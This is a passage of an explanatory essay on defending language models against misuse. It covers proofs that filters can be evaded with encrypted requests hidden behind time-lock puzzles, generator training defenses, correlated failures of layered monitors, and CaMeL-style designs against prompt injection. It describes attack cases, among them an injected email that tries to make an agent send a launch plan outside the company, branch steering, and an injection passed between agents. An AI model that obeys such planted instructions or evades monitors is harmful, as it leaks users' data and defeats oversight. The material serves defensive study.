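The proof requires only that a suitable code could exist. A real customer has to choose a code before seeing the answer and explain that code to the assistant, and an exchange classifier can read the explanation. The generator also has to apply the code correctly. Glukhov and colleagues concede that models often make mistakes on such tasks, although tools for running programs make them more reliable.

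Reading the request doesn't fully solve the problem, because a request can contain a program. By Rice's theorem, no general method can determine from a program's text whether its behavior has a given property. A monitor therefore can't always predict what a request will lead to without running it. Strictly, the theorem covers only idealized computers with unlimited memory. In practice, a monitor can also block any program it can't analyze, but it will then refuse more harmless requests.

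Glukhov and colleagues point out that an attacker can ask for harmless parts in separate conversations and then combine them, which would get past a careful generator as easily as it would a monitor. They recommend treating this as a security problem, with measures such as access controls, and don't conclude that companies should strengthen the generator.

### Hiding a request behind a puzzle

A more recent proof concerns the difference in computing power between monitor and generator. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a model M′ that an attacker about as fast as that source can prompt into producing harmful output. No input filter that runs significantly faster than M′ can tell the attacker's prompts from innocent ones.

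The proof relies on the fact that a language model chooses each token partly at random. Anyone who knows the model's probabilities can work backward from the finished text to the random bits used to generate it. The attacker replaces those bits with an encrypted harmful request, which looks just as random, so the generated text reads like an ordinary prompt. M′ recovers the bits, decrypts the request and follows it.

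To decrypt the request, M′ needs a key, which the attacker hides in a time-lock puzzle. Such a puzzle is quick to make but takes a set amount of time to solve, however many computers work on it. The one in the proof asks for

f(n, r) = r^(2^t) mod n

where n is the product of two secret primes p and q, r is a random number, and "mod n" means the remainder after dividing by n. Anyone without p and q has to square r, take the remainder, and repeat this t times in a row. The attacker knows the primes and can first replace the huge exponent 2^t with its remainder after dividing by (p − 1)(q − 1).

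If p = 5, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10, squaring r ten times modulo 55 gives 16. The attacker divides 1,024 by 40, keeps the remainder 24, and finds that 2^24 mod 55 is also 16. The shortcut saves little with such small numbers, but if t is a billion, it replaces a billion steps with a few thousand. The attacker picks a t small enough for M′ to finish the squarings but too large for the filter to finish them.

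Ball and colleagues also show that if the model cooperates with the attacker by sharing a secret key or publishing a public one, even a filter with far more computing power than the model can't detect the hidden requests. A filter that rewrites prompts can also fail, because if a watermark can be made to survive a certain kind of editing, so can a hidden request.

Another theorem covers output filters that receive both the prompt and the answer. For every model, there is a second model whose harmful answers no efficient filter can distinguish from the original model's harmless ones, even if the filter runs for longer than the model.

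### The assumption after autumn 2026

The main theorem holds only if time-lock puzzles exist, so it matters whether several discoveries in late 2026 threaten them. In October, OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long it takes to solve certain logic problems. In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), Lance Fortnow explains that the new algorithm doesn't speed up every problem of this general kind, because translating many of them into logic makes them too large. It doesn't help find p and q either, because mathematicians already had faster ways to factor large numbers, and those are still too slow to break a puzzle with a large enough n.

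In December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They didn't name the algorithms, so we can't tell from the announcement whether factoring is affected. But the Financial Times, citing two unnamed people, reported that the findings did not break a widely used system that depends on the difficulty of factoring 2,048-bit numbers, according to bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026). In November, Kovacs had reported that the larger keys remained secure, in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (2026).

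If factoring became easy, a filter could take the same shortcut as the attacker, and this puzzle would be useless. Researchers have built other puzzles from a version of Learning With Errors, a problem about regular grids of points called lattices. In November, Anthropic published a quantum attack on some highly structured lattices. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, Anthropic found no better attack on mainstream systems that use unstructured lattices, and some of its other results strengthen the case for them. Puzzles that need only unstructured lattices should therefore be safe.

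Time-lock puzzles can be built from fewer known assumptions than ordinary encryption can. *Quantum Time-Lock Puzzles in the Quantum Random Oracle Model* (2026) notes that nobody knows how to build them from only the assumptions behind shared-key encryption. Those assumptions are enough, however, for the theorem about a model that shares a secret with the attacker.

*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) denies that the mathematical foundations of digital security are crumbling. Goldwasser co-authored the theorem and co-founded an encryption company, so she is not neutral, but the public evidence supports her on this point, and the theorem's assumption still stands.

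### What this means for ordinary attackers

The proof is much weaker evidence about what customers of a real product could do, because M′ is designed to fall for the attack. It looks for hidden bits in every prompt, spends a long time on the puzzle and obeys whatever it finds. A customer can't turn the kettle company's assistant into such a model by sending it a message. Ball and colleagues admit that M′ may be contrived, but reply that weaknesses which once looked artificial have led to real losses, such as the theft of more than $60 million from Ethereum contracts in 2016.

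An input filter's failure also doesn't mean the whole stack fails. If M′ reveals the new kettle's name in plain English, an output classifier can still block the answer. The theorem about output filters shows that they can fail too, but its proof relies on a case further from ordinary misuse. The harm is hidden in a puzzle that would take exponentially longer to solve than the model takes to write the answer, so neither the filter nor the customer can solve it. This might describe a business plan whose damage appears only when somebody carries it out, but a customer who wants to know a name has to be able to read it.

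A generator with more computing power than its monitor can still understand messages the monitor can't. A company could use a monitor as capable as the generator, but then it would pay for two large models and, as Ball and colleagues point out, would have to make sure the monitor was safe too. If the generator does its own checking, it can at least understand whatever it can decode.

### Three ways to change the generator

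Developers can train the generator to reason about their rules before it answers. Guan, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI describe this method in *Deliberative Alignment* (2024). They give a model difficult requests and the relevant written policy, and have it reason about the policy before answering. A second model, which also has the policy, selects the best results. The researchers then remove the policy from the requests and train the generator on the remaining requests, reasoning and answers, so it learns to recall the rules itself. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to reward answers that follow the policy.

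The resulting model, o1, was harder to jailbreak than the earlier GPT-4o and refused fewer harmless requests. In one example, it decodes a disguised request, identifies what the user wants and refuses. A kettle assistant trained this way might infer that "number seven" would give away the name, even though the words look harmless. OpenAI's newer models have continued to improve, though probably by less than the company's fixed set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, described earlier, suggests.

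Another approach changes the generator's internal representations. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024), Zou, Phan and colleagues collect harmful and harmless texts and compare the activations of the model being trained, h_new, with those of a frozen copy of the original, h_old. Training minimizes

a · max(0, cos(h_new, h_old)) on harmful texts + b · ‖h_new − h_old‖ on harmless texts

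The cosine is 1 when two sets of activations point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The first term therefore pushes the model's processing of harmful content away from what it was before training, and the second keeps the rest of its processing the same. The weights a and b set the balance between the two terms. When a model trained this way begins to write something harmful, its output tends to break down into nonsense.

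Circuit breakers cut the average success rate of a range of attacks by 87% for one model and 90% for another. Those attacks did not adapt to the defense, though, and Nasr and colleagues later used adaptive attacks to defeat circuit breakers and 11 other defenses. Changing a model's representations, as circuit breakers do, makes harmful answers harder to obtain but does not remove the knowledge behind them.

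The third approach is to keep that knowledge out from the start. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on text from which they had removed material relevant to biological weapons. They used a list of suspicious terms to flag documents and a classifier to decide which of those to remove. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, and they saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The models still lacked the knowledge after 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. An outsider who can only send messages to a company's model can't retrain it, and so has far less power over it.

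These results may not hold for larger models, which may be able to work out some of what is missing from the science that remains. In Anthropic's experiment, also from 2025, filtering had a milder effect, reducing a model's above-chance accuracy on questions about dangerous weapons by about a third. Filtering also suits some dangers better than others. A company can leave out papers on pathogens and still have a useful assistant, but an assistant that has learned to find and fix security flaws has learned much of what it needs to exploit them.

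Removing knowledge from a model removes it for every customer. If Anthropic had removed the dangerous knowledge from the model behind both Fable and Mythos, the organizations approved to use Mythos would have lost it too.

Language models grade many of the experiments on generators, so the weaknesses of judges matter here too. Eiras and colleagues warn that a low attack success rate under an unreliable judge can give a false sense of security. People who reject monitors because judges are easy to fool should be equally cautious when a judge finds that a generator resisted an attack.

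### Refusals that depend on the first few words

A generator's refusals can depend heavily on how its answer begins. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after safety training and found that the training had mostly changed the first few tokens of their answers. A version of Llama 2 without safety training gave harmful answers to 69% of harmful requests, but only 16% when the researchers started its answer with two words of refusal. The safety-trained version often gave a harmful answer when the researchers replaced its usual opening with a different one. With the longest opening they tested, this happened 57% of the time.

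As a remedy, the researchers trained the model on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals, so that it learned to stop partway. The 57% fell to 4.5%, though a stronger automated attack still succeeded on nearly a fifth of requests. Circuit breakers address the same problem by reacting wherever harmful content appears. A model that reasons about the policy also addresses it, because the model decides before it starts writing the answer. Shallow refusals therefore look like a flaw in one way of training models, but each remedy has been tested mainly against known attacks.

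Critics also worry that a generator trained to refuse more will refuse too much. If the kettle assistant learns to avoid Larkspur, it may stop helping staff with the launch, which was half of its job. The o1 results show that a model can become safer while refusing less when it has learned the reasons for a rule. But once training has spread a habit through the whole generator, a company can't easily relax it for staff alone, as it could with a monitor's threshold.

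Retraining the generator also takes longer than retraining a classifier, because any change has to be tested against everything else the model does. Supporters of in-model defenses can reply that a new generator may force a company to retrain some of its monitors anyway. The company can also put urgent new rules in the generator's instructions until the next round of training, but this is a weak substitute because an attacker may be able to get the model to ignore them. It makes more sense to train the generator on rules that seldom change and leave newly discovered tricks to the monitor.

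Documents can supply knowledge that a model lacks. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, as it would if a search tool had fetched it. The kettle company has a simpler version of this problem. It could withhold the launch plans from the public assistant, but if that assistant can search the company's shared files, a customer may still get the name.

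One reply is that an attacker who pastes in a document already has it, and gains only the model's help in understanding it. That help can matter a great deal with a difficult scientific paper. If the model finds the document through a search, the company can check the results, but that means relying on a monitor again. O'Brien and colleagues found that adding circuit breakers helped, because these can stop the model from using what it has just read. Filtering the training data does even less against prompt injection. An assistant with no dangerous knowledge can still forward a private email if it fails to notice that the instruction came from somebody other than its user.

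## The case for several unlike layers, and the arithmetic of shared failure

Attackers have found ways past both good monitors and well-trained generators, so many designers of safeguards now combine several imperfect layers rather than look for one strong one. They reason that no layer has to be strong as long as the layers fail on different inputs, because each can catch what the others miss.

The comparison of layers to slices of Swiss cheese comes from accident research, particularly the work of the psychologist James Reason. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, describe how AI companies have adopted the idea. OpenAI lists defense in depth among its core safety principles, and Google DeepMind cites it in its plans against misuse. Anthropic's production system is also layered. All three follow a long-standing practice of nuclear engineers, who build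 a reactor to run reliably but also monitor it constantly and prepare for an emergency.

Dung and Mai compare one safety technique that fails 1% of the time with ten that each fail 10% of the time. If the ten fail independently, they all fail together once in ten billion times. If they always fail together, they fail 10% of the time, and the single technique is better. Ten layers can therefore be far safer than one of them alone or no safer at all, depending on how much their failures overlap.

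### The joint miss rate of two layers

Suppose two monitors check the same harmful answers. Let M₁ be 1 when the first monitor misses an answer and 0 when it catches it, and define M₂ in the same way for the second monitor. The averages of M₁ and M₂ are the two miss rates, p₁ and p₂. The product M₁M₂ is 1 only when both monitors miss, so its average is the joint miss rate. The covariance of M₁ and M₂ is the difference between this average and the product of the separate averages:

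cov(M₁, M₂) = joint miss rate − p₁p₂

The failure correlation, ρ, is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations. A quantity that is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0 has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)), so

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂))

If the kettle company's two monitors each miss 10% of leaks, the right-hand side becomes 0.01 + 0.09ρ. The pair then misses 1% of leaks at ρ = 0 and about 4.9% at ρ = 0.43. The second figure is realistic, since *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) found a median correlation of 0.43 between pairs of AI judges reviewing the actions of AI agents. Out of 100 leaks, the first monitor misses 10. The second catches nine of those ten if the failures are independent, but only about five if their correlation is 0.43.

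*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* points out two limits of the formula. First, the formula holds only when both layers receive the same input, and in a real stack one layer may rewrite the prompt before the next receives it. Second, ρ can reach 1 only if the two miss rates are equal. If one monitor misses 1% of leaks and the other misses 10%, the highest possible correlation is about 0.30. At that value, the weaker monitor adds nothing because it misses every leak the stronger one misses. If the two monitors were equally good, the second would still be quite useful at a correlation of 0.30. Comparisons of correlations across different pairs of layers therefore have to account for the miss rates.

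### How many layers a stack is worth

Yang converts the joint miss rate into an effective number of layers:

n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

where g is the geometric mean of the layers' miss rates, which for two layers is √(p₁p₂). The result is the number of independent layers, each with miss rate g, that would let through as much as the real stack does. For the kettle company's monitors, g is 0.1. With independent failures, n = ln(0.01) / ln(0.1) = 2. With a correlation of 0.43, n = ln(0.0487) / ln(0.1), or about 1.3. The company pays for two monitors and gets the protection of one and a third.

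When the layers differ in quality, n can overstate the benefit of combining them. With the earlier monitors that miss 1% and 10%, the joint miss rate is 1% if the weaker one adds nothing. Then g is about 3.2% and n is 1.33, even though the weaker monitor could be switched off without loss. Yang therefore reports n beside its lowest possible value, ln(smallest miss rate) / ln(g).

A high n also does not mean that a stack is safe. Two independent monitors that each miss half of all leaks count as two full layers and let through a quarter of the leaks, whereas two identical copies of a monitor that misses 1% count as one layer and let through only 1%. The measure helps in deciding whether a second layer was worth adding, but users are affected by the joint miss rate.

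### Why separately built parts fail together

Software engineers had this argument in the 1980s. They hoped to make critical programs reliable through N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the computer runs all the versions and takes a majority vote. Programs written by teams that never spoke to each other seemed likely to fail independently.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, proved that this doesn't follow. They define θ(x) as the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on input x, so θ measures how difficult each input is. Because the teams work separately, two versions fail together on a given input with probability θ(x)². The probability that both fail on a random input is the average of this:

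E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term on the right is what the value would be if the programs failed independently. The second is the variance of the difficulty, which is never negative and is zero only if every input is equally hard. Programs written by separate teams can therefore fail independently on each input and still have correlated failures across all inputs.

Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, explains the reasoning with a two-pump emergency cooling system. If the first pump fails to start, conditions are probably bad for pumps, and the second is more likely to fail as well. Similarly, when one monitor misses a leak, the leak was probably hard to spot.

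Suppose 90% of the kettle company's leaks come in ordinary sentences, and any monitor misses 1% of these. The other 10% are disguised, and any monitor misses 91% of them. Each monitor's overall miss rate is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.91 = 0.10, the same as before. But the joint rate for two monitors is

0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.91² ≈ 0.083

or 8.3%, which makes the pair worth less than 1.1 layers. Further monitors of the same kind would help very slowly. Ten of them would still miss 3.9% of leaks, compared with the one in ten billion that independence promised. Nearly everything they missed would be disguised.

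The company could buy each monitor from a different supplier and still get the same result, because the disguised leaks cause the trouble, not contact between the suppliers. Ghanem (2026) argues in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* that we should expect AI systems to share more weaknesses than human teams did. Models from different companies learn from much of the same public text, and some descend from the same base model, so they are likely to have difficulty with the same things. Changing suppliers removes only part of this common background.

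### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Knight and Leveson reported the best-known test of the independence assumption in their 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program reads radar data, checks 15 conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with each other, and accepted each version only after it had passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 versions on a million more tests and checked the answers against those of an extensively tested 28th version.

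Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, and on two of those, eight did. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, we would expect shared failures on only about 127 tests. The difference is about a hundred standard deviations, too large to plausibly be due to chance.

Shared teaching doesn't explain it either, since the shared faults that Knight and Leveson first analyzed all appeared in programs from both universities. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact mathematics but not with a computer's limited precision. More than one programmer overlooked a way three points can lie on a straight line. That oversight caused failures in two programs with different code, 231 in one and 37 in the other, and the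 first program failed on all 37 inputs where the second did.

The experiment covered one small program, and Knight and Leveson said they did not know whether the result would extend to others. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the work, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that these critics had made inaccurate statements about it. Later experiments also found that separately written programs failed together more often than they would if their failures were independent. According to Ghanem, two 2026 preprints repeated the experiment with AI coding agents instead of students and again found substantial shared failures.

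Redundancy helped on average in the experiment, although people often cite it as proof that redundancy is useless. Knight and Leveson also worked out how every possible group of three programs would have performed under a majority vote. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, report that these groups were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs, though some groups were considerably less reliable than some of the single programs. A company that builds one stack gets one combination, not the average, so it has to measure the reliability of its own stack.

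### Layers with opposite weaknesses

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that every version came from the same pool of possible programs, so an input that was hard for one was equally hard for the rest. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped this assumption. They asked what would happen if the designer made the teams use different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. Each method then has its own difficulty function, θ_A or θ_B, and the joint failure rate becomes

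E[θ_A · θ_B] = E[θ_A] · E[θ_B] + cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. This happens when the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other, and the two methods then fail together less often than two independent parts would.

Suppose half of the kettle company's leaks come in tables and half in riddles. Monitor A misses 19% of the tables and 1% of the riddles, and monitor B's rates are the reverse. Each still misses 10% overall. Together, they miss 0.19 × 0.01, or 0.19%, of each kind. Two independent monitors that each miss 10% would together miss 1%, so this pair is equivalent to about 2.7 such layers.

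Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming negative correlation between the two methods in a real application. But they add that if the methods are equally good on average, using both can't be worse than using one of them twice, and any real difference in what is hard for each method should help.

The condition that the methods are equally good matters a great deal. A second monitor with very different weaknesses may still be a poor choice if it is so unreliable that it also misses most of what the first one misses. But two mediocre monitors with opposite weaknesses can beat the two best ones on the market, so the kettle company can't just buy the two with the highest individual scores. A crude search for the word "Larkspur" would score lowest because it misses every riddle, yet it might be the best partner for a clever classifier that struggles with tables.

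These results apply to systems in which one working part is enough, such as a stack where any monitor can block an answer. Littlewood and colleagues show that in a majority vote among three parts, diversity can make the system less reliable. But when any monitor can block an answer, the false refusals of all the layers add up.

### When the attacker chooses the inputs

So far the mixture of easy and hard inputs has been fixed, as it roughly is for a pump or an aircraft. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, apply the same mathematics to two programs that watch a network for intruders:

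joint miss rate = Σ P(x) · θ_A(x) · θ_B(x), summed over all attacks x

Here P(x) is the probability that the next attack is x. Attackers control this probability, so a miss rate measured on last year's attacks depends as much on which attacks they chose as on the monitors.

In the earlier example, the company's two monitors each miss 1% of ordinary leaks and 91% of disguised ones. A customer who discovers this will send only requests that produce disguised answers, which raises the joint miss rate from 8.3% to 0.91², or about 83%. The failure correlation falls to zero because all the remaining inputs are equally hard, so the pair is now worth exactly two layers. Layers can therefore fail completely independently on the attacks they actually face and still let most of them through.

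The monitors with opposite weaknesses do much better, together missing 0.19% whether the customer asks for tables or riddles. A defender who expects intelligent opponents should therefore care more about the joint miss rate for the most effective type of attack than about the average joint miss rate.

For this reason Littlewood and Strigini want designers to measure detectors separately on each type of attack. They also point out that, even if two detectors aren't independent, together they can't miss more attacks of a given type than the better one misses alone. If the word search catches every plain mention of Larkspur, so does the stack, however bad the classifier is. An attacker who realizes this will turn to riddles, where the word search is useless and the stack is only as good as the classifier.

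Attackers also reuse what works. Littlewood and Strigini note that once intruders find a hole, they may exploit it intensively until somebody closes it. The joint miss rate can at best indicate how long the first success will take. If every attempt were an independent random draw, a customer would need about 100 attempts on average against a stack that misses 1%, and about 21 against one that misses 4.9%. After that, the customer can repeat the successful request or post it online, and the rate is little help in predicting how many leaks will follow.

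Copies of a defense help only if the attacker has to repeat the work for each copy. Littlewood and Strigini illustrate this with the 13 root servers that direct traffic on the internet. An attacker who must guess a different password for each server needs about 13 times the effort, but one who finds a back door in software that all of them run needs hardly more effort than it takes to attack one. Running different software on the servers would help against the back door. They think it is even better to choose each layer for its strength against whatever is most likely to get past the others, which they call tailored diversity. If riddles are getting through, the kettle company should buy a monitor that is good at riddles, even if another product has a better overall score.

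Early research on image recognition showed that an adaptive attacker can defeat a combination of defenses. The defenses were meant to stop adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly so that a classifier misidentifies them. In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) studied two defenses whose parts were meant to complement each other and a third that combined three independent defenses. An attacker who adapted to the defenses beat every part and all three combinations with only slight changes to the images.

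A likely reason is that each part still had many holes, and the attacker could search for an image that passed through a hole in every part. There are countless ways to alter an image slightly, and only one has to work, so an attacker may easily find holes that line up even if they rarely do by chance. The kettle company's customer has less freedom, because the request must still make sense to the generator, and often learns less from a failed attempt. The 2017 result therefore doesn't predict what will happen to every stack, but it does show that a designer can't get a strong defense simply by combining weak ones.

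### Whether safety techniques share their failure modes

Dung and Mai apply the same concern to the training of AI systems. They focus mainly on models that might cause harm on their own and leave out monitoring, so their argument applies only indirectly to outside attackers. They consider seven safety techniques and seven failure modes, meaning conditions under which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing. One is that a model learns early in training to pretend that it shares people's goals. Another is that judging a piece of work is about as hard as doing it.

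Three of the techniques are cheap and fit easily into the way companies already train models. In the first, people rate a model's answers and training reinforces the ones they prefer. In the second, another AI model gives the ratings, and in the third, a weaker model supervises the training of a stronger one. Dung and Mai find that all three may fail under the same five conditions, largely because they rely on the same training process. A company that used all three might therefore overestimate its protection, which could be little better than one technique would provide.

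Six of the seven techniques could fail if a model behaves well in training but generalizes from it in a dangerous way. Dung and Mai conclude that catastrophe is more likely than it would be with independent safeguards. They want researchers to favor techniques that fail in unusual circumstances, sometimes even over techniques that fail less often.

Their evidence is weaker than the evidence from the software experiments. They judged each technique by reasoning about it, not by testing it, and they call the analysis exploratory and uncertain. A condition listed as a cause of failure for two techniques may also be rare, or may make them fail on different inputs. The analysis can suggest where failures might overlap, but it can't provide a value for ρ.

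A defender of layering can accept that failures overlap and still recommend more layers. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* notes that a second layer reduces the joint miss rate whenever it catches anything the first misses. Knight and Leveson's programs shared many faults, but groups of three were still far more reliable on average than single programs. The overlap also depends on which layers the designer picks. Dung and Mai themselves find that debate and representation engineering would cover almost all of each other's weaknesses. In debate, two models argue before a judge, while representation engineering is the family of methods that includes circuit breakers.

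This reply means giving up the multiplication that made ten weak layers look so powerful, but it seems right about which layers to choose. Yang found that two AI judges were worth only about 1.2 to 1.4 layers, while one judge and a set of fixed rules were worth about 1.9 to 2.1. The rules match patterns in the text of an action and use no language model, so they have less in common with the judge than a second judge would. But Yang didn't test against an adaptive attacker. Someone who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them, leaving only the judge to stop it.

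## The case for limits outside the model: rules, permissions and accounts

An attacker can get around Yang's fixed rules by rewording an action, but other rules depend on facts that rewording can't change, such as where a piece of data came from or which account sent a request. If the kettle company's public assistant has no permission to open the launch plans, no customer's message can get it to read them.

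Some security researchers think limits outside the model should be used against the most serious threats. Generators and monitors both judge text that an attacker at least partly controls, and in October 2025 Nasr and colleagues showed that adaptive attackers can defeat most published defenses that rely on such judgments. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes inspecting prompts for malicious content as an arms race that "guarantees nothing."

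The right limit depends on who the attacker is. In a prompt injection, the user is honest and the attacker wrote text that the agent reads, so a designer can restrict what that text can make the agent do. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker, so the company has to restrict what the user's account can do.

### A planner that never reads the email

The best-known design against prompt injection is CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues published in 2025. It builds on a 2023 proposal by the software developer Simon Willison to divide an agent's work between two language models.

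Suppose an employee of the kettle company asks an agent to summarize the supplier's latest email and send the summary to Maya in logistics. An attacker has hidden in that email an instruction to send the launch plan to an outside address. An ordinary agent may obey it, because the agent reads the email in the same conversation in which it decides what to do next.

In CaMeL, one model acts as the planner. It reads the employee's request and the descriptions of the available tools, and then writes a short program:

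```
email = get_latest_email("supplier")
summary = quarantined_model("Summarize this email", email)
send_email("Maya", summary)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It fetches the email and stores it without showing it to the planner. The second, quarantined model reads the email and writes the summary, but it can't use any tools. The interpreter then sends the summary to Maya.

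The hidden instruction reaches only the quarantined model. It may spoil the summary, but the program has no line that sends the launch plan, and nothing in the email can add one. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this property control-flow integrity. An agent has control-flow integrity if its actions stay within a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information.

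An attacker can still do harm by changing the data that the agent's plan uses. If the employee asks the agent to send the launch plan to the address in the supplier's email, the attacker only has to replace the address. CaMeL therefore tags every value. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a proposal to extend the design, explains that the tags record where the value came from and who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their tags.

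Before each use of a tool, the interpreter runs a policy, which is code that checks the tags and allows or denies the action. The kettle company's policy might allow an email only if the recipient may read everything in it. Since only staff may read the launch plan, the interpreter won't send it to the attacker's address, however convincing their email is. A check like this doesn't interpret the text, so it is unlikely to make the same mistakes as a model that does.

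*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) describes a monitor split the same way, with one part that reads the untrusted content and a second that gives the verdict. The attacker can't address the second part directly but may still mislead it through what the first part reports.

### Tasks that a strict policy makes impossible

Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on the banking section of AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection. The section pairs each of 16 tasks with each of nine attacks, for 144 pairs. In 97 of them, the attack requires an action that a plan for the task would never contain, such as a payment when the user only wanted a summary of recent transactions. Separating the planner from the data should stop these attacks without any policy. In the other 47, the plan already contains the kind of action the attacker needs, so the defense depends on the policy.

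CaMeL let a few attacks through with its policies switched off. Switching them on blocked every attack in the runs that finished, but CaMeL then completed only 18 of 48 attempts at ordinary tasks, about half as many as without the policies. Under comparable policies, another system went from completing 15 of the 21 tasks in AgentDojo's workplace-chat section to completing 8. Its developers observed that many tasks "involve flows that no secure policy would admit." If a user asks an agent to pay an invoice, for instance, the amount and account number have to come from a document that somebody else wrote.

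As a remedy, Garby and colleagues propose an explicit command, "endorse," which makes the program treat an untrusted value as trusted. The planner has to write the command before the agent has read any untrusted data, and a reviewer can see exactly where it appears. With this command, their agent completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did without policies and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

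Both successful attacks involved the same task, in which the user asked the agent to make a payment according to a text file and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Without the endorse command, the agent blocked the attack but couldn't make a legitimate payment from a file either. CaMeL's developers had run into the same case and excluded it from the threats their design covers. A rule about where data came from can't help when the user has told the agent to follow whatever instructions the data contains. The company could instead require a person to confirm the payment, or limit payments to accounts it has used before.

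### Planning without seeing the data

CaMeL also fails some tasks when no policy is in force, because the planner has to anticipate what the agent will find. If the supplier's email contains only "see attachment," an ordinary agent can open the attachment, but CaMeL can open it only if the planner already included that step.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on a set of industrial maintenance tasks, using teams of agents built on five models. It lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most failures came from committing to a plan too early. In some cases, a tool returned data for the wrong machine or dates, and the program carried on because none of its steps checked for that. The smaller drop for stronger models suggests that the drop will shrink as planners improve, although the trend isn't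 perfectly regular.

Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to plan for. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planner writes a program with branches for everything that might appear, such as a login page or a cookie notice. These programs average about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for CaMeL's programs in AgentDojo. About half of each program never runs.

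Foerster and colleagues report that the design keeps up to 57% of frontier models' performance when allowed five attempts per task. Of the 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without the defense, the isolated version completed 62 within five attempts but only 31 on the first. The first-attempt result is more relevant to someone who wants an agent to book a flight once.

The many branches also give an attacker more ways to influence the program. A misleading web page can't add a step to the program, but it can make the quarantined model report something false, which may send the program down a branch that suits the attacker. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. They tried to prevent it by having other models double-check the reports, but both of the attacks they built got past these checks. The attacker is still much more limited than before, because the planner wrote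 every available branch. Policies help less here than with email, because a click at a given point on the screen could mean almost anything.

### Where the guarantee stops

CaMeL's guarantee covers one agent and can fail when agents give each other work. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team in which one agent read a database of job applicants, another sent messages and a third coordinated them. All three used CaMeL. The researchers planted an instruction in the database, which neither the coordinator's planner nor the database agent's planner read. But the coordinator's program copied the applicants' details into its request to the messaging agent. That agent's planner treated the whole request as coming from its user and added an email to an outsider.

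Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, any team of this kind with a tool that returns untrusted data will fail in the same way on some request. Their remedy is to split each request that one agent sends another into an instruction, which the receiving planner reads, and a set of values, which it doesn't. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output.

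In their tests, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time on average without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and never with the new scheme, which caused little further loss in completed tasks. GPT-5.5 also resisted every attack without CaMeL, so the zero is limited evidence for the scheme. An adaptive attacker would have been a harder test. The better evidence is the argument that untrusted text cannot reach a planner if the interpreter tracks it correctly.

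That condition is hard to meet. Garby and colleagues point out that a program can reveal a secret by not taking an action. Suppose it sets a marker to "yes" and changes it to "no" only if the secret fails some test. If the secret passes, the program leaves the marker alone and CaMeL never tags it as secret, but anyone who sees the marker learns the result. An injected email can't make the planner write such a program, so this is more a gap in the guarantee than an easy route for attackers. To close such gaps, Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language in which tags follow every value through every step. They used the proof checker Lean to prove that data can influence only what its tags permit, unless the program uses the endorse command or the data affects only whether the program finishes.

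A company can't prove that it chose the right policy. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreaks and defenses, notes that CaMeL assumes its policies are correct. It also notes that several permitted steps may still combine to cause a leak. For example, the kettle company might let its agent write the launch date in the staff calendar and share that calendar with suppliers, which together could reveal the date to them.

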